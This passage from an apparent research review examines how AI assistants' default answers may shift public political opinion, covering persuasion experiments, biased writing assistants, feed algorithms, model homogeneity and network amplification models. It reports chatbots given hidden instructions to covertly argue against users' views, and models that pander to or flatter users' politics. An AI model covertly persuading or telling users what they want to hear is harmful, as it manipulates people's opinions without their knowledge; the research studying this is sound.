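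Some of the changes in opinion had a common direction. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal with the results of earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. Opinions tended to move the same way after a policy chat as they had after a poll. This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so the content of the policy conversations must have mattered. The six models had very similar effects, which suggests that switching between popular assistants might not make much difference.

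The standard deviation of opinions on the political questions rose by 0.11 points after the conversations with the models, whereas deliberation in the polls had brought people's views closer together, lowering it by 0.13. Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery as a possible cause, since a model that tells people what they want to hear would leave each side's views unchanged or make them more extreme. They couldn't confirm this, and the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group.

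Talking to an assistant out loud may also change people's opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared three versions of a voice chatbot: one took the stance that something had gone "too far", one that it had "not gone far enough", and one took neither side. The neutral version still moved opinions in the "not far enough" direction, by a little over a third as much as the version that took that stance. An assistant that isn't instructed to persuade can therefore have a good fraction of the effect of one that is, at least on one issue and right after the conversation.

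### Writing with a slanted assistant

The largest effect from text that users didn't recognise as slanted comes from a study of AI autocomplete. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. If someone typed "In my view", the assistant might suggest completing the sentence with a claim that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

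People who used a slanted AI assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who wrote without it, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even those who rejected every suggestion moved toward its side, and warnings made no difference. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

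Half a point is nearly five times the gap that Shu and colleagues found between default summaries and Wikipedia, also on a five-point scale. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the half-point figure comes from a writing assistant that researchers built to slant the same way in every sentence. A real default's slant would be weaker and less consistent. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had reported a similar effect from an assistant that they, too, had built to favour one side, in their case on whether social media is good for society.

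Still, Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the models people actually use also slant the posts they edit. Writing with such a model probably shifts the writer's opinions a little too, but no one has measured how much.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Many of the best-known experiments on AI and political opinion test chatbots instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that long conversations packed with information were the most effective at changing political attitudes. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for a candidate could change how people felt about that candidate.

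In such experiments, researchers pay people to have a political conversation they might never have had otherwise. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and the other usual features, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

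In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else had one about autumn.

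Velez and colleagues chose a topic, UBI, on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. Few politicians talk about it, so most people don't have firm opinions on it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs or money. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion nevertheless moved attitudes by only 0.034 SD (95% interval from just below zero to 0.069), while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The team estimates that in a vote among participants on a UBI of $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the overt conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

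Many people in the stealth group never encountered the chatbot's message about UBI, so it had no chance to persuade them. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and home-page buttons suggesting economic topics, and the share rose to 60%. The chatbot brought up UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

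Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD,

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The messages were short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

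More exposure didn't lead to larger changes in opinion either. The team used people's conversations before the test to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so we can't infer from this what effect fifty would have.

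Recency may have mattered more. The effect was about 0.10 SD among people who had given the chatbot a chance to influence their opinions in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had done so in the week before it. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them and the rest could explain the pattern, but an effect that faded within days would also produce it.

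People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to find the chatbot biased and to feel it was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to make this kind of persuasion stronger without making it easier to detect.

### How often people bring up politics

Default slant can affect political opinions only when people get answers that bear on politics. Most published counts of how often this happens come from Anthropic. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude in one week of September. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reported figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used another Anthropic dataset, which sorts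 conversations by their main subject.

| What counts as political | When | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything touching on politics, policy or social issues | September 2026 | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | September 2026 | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | September 2026 | 0.01% |
| Anything touching on politics | Election Day 2026 | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | Election Day 2026 | More than 5% |
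| Politics or public records as the main subject | April and May 2026 | About 0.5% |
| The midterms, on Velez and colleagues' platform | August and September 2026 | 0.7% |

The broadest September count of political use of Claude is more than ten times the count for elections, so people can honestly describe such use as either rare or fairly common. The share also varies with the election calendar. The share for elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. Earlier in the year, Free Systems estimated that holding a primary raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%.

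Even a small share of conversations can reach many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has about 520 a year. At the September rates, about 30 of those would touch on politics and two or three would be about elections. These are averages, and a few keen users probably account for much of the total. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, and none of these counts measures how long a conversation lasted or how much the person cared about the answer.

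They also miss conversations that nobody would call political. Homework was one of the most common subjects in the data that Free Systems used, at over 3.5% of conversations, and the student's question about 1919 might well have been counted as homework. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, and 0.04% were about abortion. A slant in how an assistant explains rent or redundancy could therefore reach far more people than a slant on abortion.

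Most people who do ask about politics want information. Only 3% of the political conversations that Free Systems counted ended in advice or a recommendation. The exceptions tend to involve obscure choices. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude about strategic voting in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. She had asked it to consult progressive groups, so the advice wasn't a default output. But she was undecided between two candidates, and a slight difference in emphasis could plausibly have determined her vote.

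### What stealth persuasion tells us about defaults

The 0.034 SD effect isn't necessarily an upper limit for defaults, even though it came from eight weeks with a chatbot instructed to persuade. The stealth chatbot's main difficulty was finding a chance to mention UBI. A default slant doesn't have that problem, because the student raises the strike herself, and the slant affects the whole summary rather than a sentence or two added to a conversation about something else. She also wants to know the answer, while a person planning a household budget may skim past a remark about UBI.

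A default slant is also harder to notice. The stealth chatbot kept returning to one policy and arguing for the side its user disliked, while the strike summary doesn't keep bringing up one subject and might match what the reader already thinks.

A default slant is usually milder than an argument. A slanted account of a strike, for example, doesn't state that the strikers were right. The slant may also differ from topic to topic, so that its effects partly cancel out. People who never ask about a subject won't see the slanted text unless it reaches them another way, such as through an AI summary in their search results.

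There is another reason not to treat the 0.034 SD as a measure of opinion drift. The chatbot argued against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519, because it always opposed the user's own view. If everyone had moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction, the group's average would have fallen by only

0.034 × (903 − 519) ÷ 1,422 ≈ 0.009 SD.

The effect would mostly have been to bring the two sides slightly closer together. The effects of a default that leans the same way for everyone wouldn't cancel out like this.

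A pilot for the same project came closer to testing a default slant and found a bigger effect. In July, Velez and colleagues gave 4,423 participants a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions about social media and mental health. The instructions applied only once the user brought up social media. The chatbot then either argued that social media is good for mental health, without volunteering any harms, or gave both sides roughly equal weight. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one.

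That is close to the 0.14 SD for Shu and colleagues' default summaries, though this could be a coincidence. The one-sided chatbot was more slanted than an ordinary assistant would be, because it was instructed to leave out the harms. The researchers also paid people to bring up social media, so the pilot doesn't show how many would have done so anyway. But it shows that a slant on a subject the user raises can have several times the effect of a message the chatbot has to slip in.

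The effect in the pilot fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, by which time it was no longer statistically significant. But eight weeks after the instruction was removed, people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. So a change in attitude may mostly fade while a mistaken impression of what experts think remains.

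If the effects of default slants fade at a similar rate, their size at any time depends mainly on who has asked recently. Suppose a tenth of the public had asked about social media in the past few days and each of them had moved by the full 0.17 SD. The average shift across the public would be 0.017 SD, or about 0.7 percentage points near an even split, and most of it would be gone in two months unless people asked again. An assistant that gives the same slant every time could keep renewing the effect, but nobody has tested that.

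Based on these numbers, my cautious estimate is that a default slant probably moves the opinions of people who ask about a subject by around 0.1 standard deviations at most if they know little about it, and by much less if they already have firm views.

### Default feeds on X and Facebook

Social media feeds offer another way to study how a default affects opinion over several weeks. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

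Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The switch didn't detectably change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

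Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. This matches an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with the platforms' owner, Meta, during the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one produced no detectable change in political attitudes. The experiment tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, though many people took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect opinion.

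Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. When the algorithm was off, people kept following those activists and seeing their posts. The same thing might have happened on Facebook, or the two companies' algorithms might have had different effects. We can't tell which from the Meta experiment, because it didn't switch the algorithm on for people who had been without it.

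The result on X matters for AI assistants because it shows that a default can shift opinion even if it contains no argument. The shift was more than three times as large as the one the stealth chatbot produced, and took about as long. It was not necessarily intentional, since an earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

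But a feed probably affects people more than an assistant does, because it shows them political posts they didn't ask for and changes what they see later by changing whom they follow. An assistant has no exact equivalent, although its memory of a user or the sources it recommends might have a similar effect. The result also comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen not to use X's default feed before the experiment, and they may react to it differently from other people.

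These experiments also suggest that a slanted default could have done harm even if existing users' opinions stayed the same after the developer replaced it with a balanced one. The slanted default might have changed those users' opinions long before the switch.

### Evidence that would change minds

People who think defaults have little effect can point to the stealth experiment and to how quickly the effect of the social media pilot faded. They should reconsider if the Seattle strike result holds with current models and a hundred subjects, when people ask their own questions and researchers follow up months later. A shift that grew with use would be especially hard to dismiss, because it would mean people were renewing the effect faster than it wore off.

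People who think defaults are powerful can cite the result on X and the finding that most users of a slanted writing assistant thought it was balanced. They should reconsider if a larger version of the Seattle experiment found an effect near zero, or if the opinions of people who often asked about a subject changed no more than those of people who asked once.

Evidence on whether users notice a default slant would affect the argument over who should answer for it. If people could usually spot one after a few weeks with an assistant, it would be more reasonable to expect them to allow for it. If they couldn't, but a developer's routine tests could detect it, more of the responsibility would fall on the developer.

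A developer could settle much of this by giving some new users the existing default and others a version corrected for balance. New users matter because of what happened on X. The developer would survey both groups' opinions before they started and again several months later, then compare people across the groups who had raised the same subjects. If it measured opinions as precisely as Velez and colleagues did, it would need about 7,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 SD. That is more than most academics can recruit, but a tiny fraction of a popular assistant's users.

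## Whether individual shifts add up across a population

A difference of 0.03 SD between two groups of users would matter to public opinion only if most people had moved the same way. Suppose everyone who reads default outputs about strikes moves by 0.1 SD. If they all move towards the strikers, their average opinion moves by 0.1 SD too. If 60% move towards the strikers and 40% move away, the average moves by only

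0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 SD.

If each person's direction is random, the average hardly moves at all, no matter how many people read the answers.

If people use the same model, their opinions might shift in the same direction because they read similar answers. Users of different models would shift in the same direction only if the models lean the same way.

### Whether different models give the same answers

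Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times per request. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were. Identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

Answers from the same model were very repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases.

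These scores look less striking next to a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and noted that it was not a matched comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even if they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs like this, with different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average similarities between different models are therefore about what one would expect from answers that don't share an idea.

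Some sameness remains, because the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, by having a model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether 750 people would have given much more varied answers.

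Models' shared tendency to write about rivers is also weak evidence that they take the same political positions. Two models could describe the Seattle strike in almost the same words and still differ on whether the mayor overreacted.

### Which way nine models tilt people's posts

In an editing experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models draft or improve people's posts on contested topics and measured the direction in which the posts' stance shifted. Five text classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the score after editing minus the score before.

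The main results exclude posts that ended up on the other side, because a user would be unlikely to publish one. But these flips show the direction of the bias clearly. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the nine models.

| Topic | Flipped from against to in favour | Flipped from in favour to against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 17–61% | 0.3–4% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 15–57% | 1–6% |
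| Gun control | 15–37% | 0.2–3% |
| Death penalty | 0.3–2% | 11–23% |
| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% |
| Donald Trump | 4–12% | 3–10% |

On the first four topics, all nine models flipped texts in the same direction at least four times as often as in the other. Eight of the nine leaned against atheism. The models agreed less on Trump. Seven flipped more posts in his favour and two flipped more against him, mostly by small margins. So the models share a direction on many topics, but that direction doesn't always match one party's platform.

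In one case, a model turned a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged as a climate change hoax, into a warning that ended with "#ClimateAction". The classifiers were right about 82% of the time on feminism, so some of the apparent changes in stance may be classification errors. Politeness could explain others, since a hostile post against feminism may look more favourable once a model removes the hostility. Neither classification errors nor politeness easily explains why posts about the death penalty shifted in the opposite direction.

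Eight of the nine models were publicly downloadable, and most were small. The only proprietary one, GPT-5.6 Luna, had some of the lowest flip rates on most topics, so the assistants most people use may distort less than the table suggests. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the models lean the same way because their developers trained them on largely overlapping internet data. If so, a new competitor trained on the same data would probably add little variety.

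Writers would surely notice if a post argued against their view, but they may miss a smaller change. In Röttger and colleagues' study of political paragraphs, people could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways.

That study also found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted text in similar ways. Readers rated the writers on 29 characteristics, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions on the same characteristic. The average distortion was almost the same size for all three, so changing assistants would have made little difference.

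But a shared distortion doesn't necessarily move average opinion. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, whichever side they were on. Paragraphs for and against the strikers would both sound firmer, so readers might conclude that the public was more divided than it was, even though the average stayed the same.

### Similar wording and similar opinions

The AI also made writers harder to tell apart. Readers' ratings varied significantly less on 22 of the 29 characteristics. The standard deviation for how confident a writer seemed fell from 24.1 to 20.5, largely because the AI raised the apparent confidence of the least confident tenth or so of writers by about 18 points and barely changed that of those who already sounded confident.

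These people came to sound alike, but they may not have come to agree. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review the research on convergence in language, perspective and reasoning, treating each separately. They trace all three partly to how models work. Predicting the next word favours common continuations, and training on human preferences tends to reduce variety further. People then absorb the common phrases and ideas, and their writing may end up in later training data.

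The evidence in the review is strongest for language. For example, style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and it has become harder to infer a writer's personality or background from the text. Much of the evidence on perspective concerns what models write when asked to represent groups. They tend to give the mainstream view, or a group's average view without the disagreement inside it. This evidence is a reason to expect readers' views to converge, but it doesn't show whether they have.

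Experiments on writing have the same limitation. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. In another, by Padmakumar and He, writing with a model made argumentative essays less diverse. The paper also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style became more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same.

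*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) distinguishes convergence in claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing. These types affect public opinion differently. If every essay about Seattle opened with "a pivotal moment in American labour history", public opinion would be unaffected. If they all used the strike kitchens as their main example, readers might come away with similar impressions. If they all concluded that the strikers were right, that would be good evidence that the students' opinions had converged, though some might have written what they thought the teacher wanted.

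Only a survey of what people believe can settle whether opinions have converged. So far, the evidence that people write more alike is much better than the evidence that they think more alike.

### How a network can enlarge a bias

Even a small shared bias could grow if people influence each other through text that an AI has altered. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI sits between users. Their model extends a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 and that researchers have since tested on real groups.

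Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each person starts with an innate opinion, and in every round forms a new one by averaging two things:

new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them.

The number λ measures stubbornness. A person with λ = 1 never changes their opinion, while someone with λ near 0 mostly adopts the average of what their neighbours seem to think. Some neighbours can count for more than others in that average.

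The AI changes each opinion x that passes through it into

m × x + (1 − m) × ν.

Here m is the AI's fidelity, the share of the original opinion that the AI preserves. The neutral point ν is the one opinion that the AI passes on unchanged, and the AI pulls all other opinions towards it. In effect, everyone gains an extra neighbour whose opinion is fixed at ν.

Suppose a town's average opinion on a new strike law is 0.45, slightly against it. Let λ be 0.3, m be 0.9 and ν be 0.7, so that the AI leans in favour. If people publish their innate opinions through the AI, the average of what others read is

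0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.475.

The difference of 0.025 is the one-off bias. It is the whole effect if nobody reacts to what they read.

People then react, and because they give 70% of the weight to their neighbours, the average opinion rises by 0.7 × 0.025 = 0.0175 in the first round. In the second round they write from these slightly changed opinions, and the AI pulls the text towards 0.7 again, which adds about 0.011. Each addition is m(1 − λ) = 0.63 times the one before, so together they come to 0.0175 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.047. The town ends up at 0.497, almost evenly divided.

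Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general formula for the ratio of the final shift to the one-off bias:

amplification factor = (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

For the town it is 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07) = 1.89, and 1.89 × 0.025 gives the same 0.047. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real town.

The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn, everyone has the same total influence on others, and all posts go through the same AI. A celebrity with a million followers would break the second condition, while friends who influence each other equally would meet it. Even when the formula applies, the network enlarges the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With stubbornness at 0.5 in the town, the factor would be 0.91, so the final shift would be smaller than the one-off bias. Lowering stubbornness to 0.1 would raise the factor to 4.7.

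The direction of the shift depends on the AI's neutral point, ν. An AI with ν at 0.45 wouldn't move the town's average, though it would still make people's posts look closer together than their opinions were. An AI with ν at 0.3 would push the town further against the law.

For the student reading a strike summary, the AI changes her opinion rather than her posts. Suppose the summary moves her innate opinion once and she then talks to her friends without any AI between them. Under the same conditions on stubbornness and influence, conversation spreads her shift among them but leaves the total shift unchanged. If a tenth of the town moved up by 0.1, the town's average would settle 0.01 higher, which is the average of the individual shifts. The larger effect in the model comes from an AI that distorts every message in every round, so it applies more to writing assistants and features like "Explain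 this post" than to private questions.

### What it takes to reach 8.9

In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure is for opinions on abortion in a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million follower connections. The researchers used the changes that the model Gemma 3 12B had made to real posts. Those changes don't follow the straight line that the formula assumes.

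Only the network and the edits came from data. The researchers chose users' innate opinions, placing one camp around 0.25 and another around 0.75, and varied the size of the camps and how stubborn users were. They assumed that 60% of users had the AI edit every post they wrote on the subject, for 100 rounds. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and it was largest when the camps were almost equal in size and the AI's edits favoured the smaller one.

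The simple formula can produce a factor of 8.9 only if λ is about 0.1 or lower, whatever the value of m. This means that people give their own starting opinion about a tenth of the weight or less, and give the rest to what they read on the network. That seems unrealistic for abortion, on which many people have held firm views for years. It might be more realistic for a new subject that people first hear about online.

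The model also leaves out newspapers, family conversations and events, which could counteract or reinforce the AI's influence. Readers in the model take each post at face value, although real readers might learn to discount text that sounds like AI. The model also assumes that everyone who uses AI uses the same one, which fits a feature built into a platform but not people who each choose their own assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the effect directly would require a large study of users on a real platform.

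Even so, the simulations weaken the argument that a bias can be ignored if it has little effect on individual users. Tests of one user at a time don't measure what happens when the user's friends read the result and reply, so an effect that looks negligible in such a test could be several times larger across a network, or smaller if people are stubborn enough.

### Answers that follow the user

By contrast, a lean that depends on the user pushes people's opinions apart. For example, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's answers tilted 0.10 SD towards the user's own side when memory was on. If that tilt moved equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans by equal amounts, the average opinion would not change.

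But personalisation doesn't remove a lean that all users share. The audit compared each person's answers with memory on and memory off, so a slant present in both would not show up in the 0.10 figure. Suppose a shared slant moves everyone 0.05 SD to the left, and personalisation moves each half of the public 0.03 SD towards its own side. The left half moves 0.08 SD to the left and the right half moves 0.02 SD to the left, so the average still moves 0.05 SD to the left.

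*AI Pandering* (2026) reports a much stronger tendency to follow the user. In the study, language models played users with different politics and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts with different users, and the effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

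*AI Pandering* found that the chatbots recommended different news outlets to users on different political sides, while the Princeton team found no substantial differences in the sources ChatGPT used. This may be because the simulated users revealed their politics over several turns of the same conversation, whereas the Princeton participants asked fixed questions, so ChatGPT had to rely on what it remembered about them. Real people may also reveal less about their politics than a language model playing a partisan.

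An experiment with real people suggests that a chatbot may change its stance more than the people it talks to change theirs. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants discussed a motion with a chatbot that began on the opposite side. Compared with people who only read fixed statements, their opinions changed by an extra 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The chatbot's stance changed by an extra 1.2 points, and the gap between the two sides roughly halved. A chatbot that moves toward the view of everyone it talks to can't shift them all in one direction, although it may leave each of them more sure of being right.

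Whether individual shifts add up depends on whom people talk to afterwards. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, each person heard from another member of the group and, in most versions, from an AI. The researchers then compared the final ratings, on a five-point scale, with those of groups that had no AI.

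An AI instructed to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.07 points in mixed groups. In groups of similar people it changed the rating by 0.12, apparently because members had been pushing each other towards an extreme and the AI interrupted this. An AI that disagreed with each user and tailored its reply to their background had a larger effect, 0.21 points even in mixed groups. Knowing the user's background made little difference if the AI stayed neutral.

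These results suggest that the same default could have different effects in different communities. They don't show whether such effects add up, because Grisold and Schneider averaged the size of the change on each statement and ignored its direction. Language models also played all the people, and a model playing a churchgoer in her sixties may change its answers in response to an argument that a real churchgoer has heard many times before. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses for later studies, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

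### A pull towards the centre

Chatbots may instead draw both sides towards the centre. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), the journalist John Burn-Murdoch reported that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he argues that the printing press and TikTok gave a voice to radicals and outsiders, whereas radio and television were expensive to run and favoured elites and experts. He expects chatbots to resemble radio and television.

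If he is right, defaults would mainly make opinions converge. They could also shift opinion in one direction, because the centre differs between chatbots. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek slightly to the left and Grok slightly to the right, according to UnHerd (2026).

The UnHerd article, by the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, severely criticises the test. Burn-Murdoch used language models as the users and gave half of them beliefs from survey data. To estimate how far a conversation would move someone, he took a weighted average of the user's opinion (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%). Rosen-Birch objects that the study cited in support of these weights tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and did not find that people in general move a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's view. He adds that the test ignores chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

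The fixed weights are a serious problem because they produce some of the result by arithmetic. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer a, then a user with opinion x ends up at 0.8x + 0.2a. The gap between any two users' opinions therefore shrinks by 20%, even if a is extreme.

The test can still show whether a chatbot's answers are less spread out than its users' opinions. If they are, people who move towards the answers will move closer together. If the chatbot repeats each user's view back, nothing changes, and if it exaggerates their views, users move apart. But the 20% was an assumption, so the test can't show whether real people would move, or how far.

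This also suggests how the pull to the centre and the tilt towards the user could both be real. The tilt in the Princeton audit was small, so Democrats and Republicans still got quite similar answers. A committed partisan might therefore read an answer that leaned slightly towards her side but was still more moderate than she was. It might draw her towards the centre if she noticed the moderate content, but if she noticed only the agreement, it might confirm her views and move her further from the centre.

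Individual shifts seem likely to share a direction on topics where many models lean the same way, and personalisation as weak as the Princeton team found probably wouldn't cancel this out. The case is weaker for party politics, because the models showed no strong common direction on Trump and their answers follow the user to some extent. Few people tell a chatbot their views on the 1919 Seattle strike, so its default answer has little to adapt to and may slant much the same way for everyone.

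### Feedback between users and models

All of this assumes that the AI's lean is fixed, but developers keep training new models on text and ratings from people who have used the old ones. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could entrench a false belief so firmly that contrary evidence no longer corrects it.

The problem is that the same opinion can be counted twice. Suppose a student reads the false claim that the Seattle strike won higher pay and repeats it online. The next model is trained on her post, among many others, and its answer to her repeats the claim with more confidence. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on her own post.

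Qiu and colleagues turn this into a model with one AI and many users, who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user gets a stream of private evidence, which is noisy but accurate on average. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. Let n be the number of users, a the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and b the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party's belief as much as one's own. If

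n × a × b > 1,

the loop feeds on itself, and the group is certain not to settle on the truth. Otherwise everyone's belief eventually reaches it.

The threshold is easy to pass if the weights stay fixed as the number of users grows. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 on each side are enough, and with millions, almost any fixed weights would do. But the AI's weight on each person should fall as more people use it, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to work this way. If the AI gives each user a weight of 1/n, the product is b, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. So the result depends heavily on how a developer's training combines what users say, which the model doesn't determine.

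They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, each played by a small language model, repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a falling population would be good for young people. In every run, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the agents received no new outside evidence, and the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority.

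To study real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 conversations from one year of WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They extracted millions of concepts from the users' messages, picked out those most connected with morality, politics or religion, and scored the diversity of the concepts by how closely related they were to one another. A low score meant that people were writing about a narrower range of things.

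The feedback loop, if real, should make diversity start to fall faster when a newer version, trained on more recent human text, replaces an older one. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes with enough data. The researchers also followed the most active users individually and controlled for differences between them. In that analysis, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

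Over the year, messages to GPT-4 about moral, political and religious matters became less diverse, but those to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. If people's ideas were narrowing in general, messages to both models should have become less diverse. Some users may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

Messages are also an imperfect guide to opinions. People who ask about fewer subjects may still disagree about them just as much. A new version may also have been better at some tasks, which would change what people used it for without changing what they believed. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users, then compare how those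 users' ideas change with how other users' ideas do.

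## How drift can be measured and traced to one system

An experiment with a browser extension has a comparison group, but a whole country does not. Everyone lives with the defaults that companies actually released, and nobody can observe what the same people would have thought under different ones. Opinion drift is the difference between the two:

drift = average opinion under the actual defaults − average opinion under the baseline.

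For convergence, the standard deviation replaces the average, and a negative result means that opinions have moved closer together. A good poll can estimate the first term, but researchers have to infer the second because it describes something that never happened.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose that under the actual defaults, the public gives an average rating of 5.2 out of 10 when asked how justified the Seattle strikers were. The table gives invented averages for four baselines.

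| Baseline | Average under the baseline | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People read an encyclopedia instead | 5.0 | +0.2 |
| People use a search engine that puts a union's history first | 5.5 | −0.3 |
| Nobody looks the strike up | 5.1 | +0.1 |
| People use a rival model with the same slant | 5.2 | 0 |

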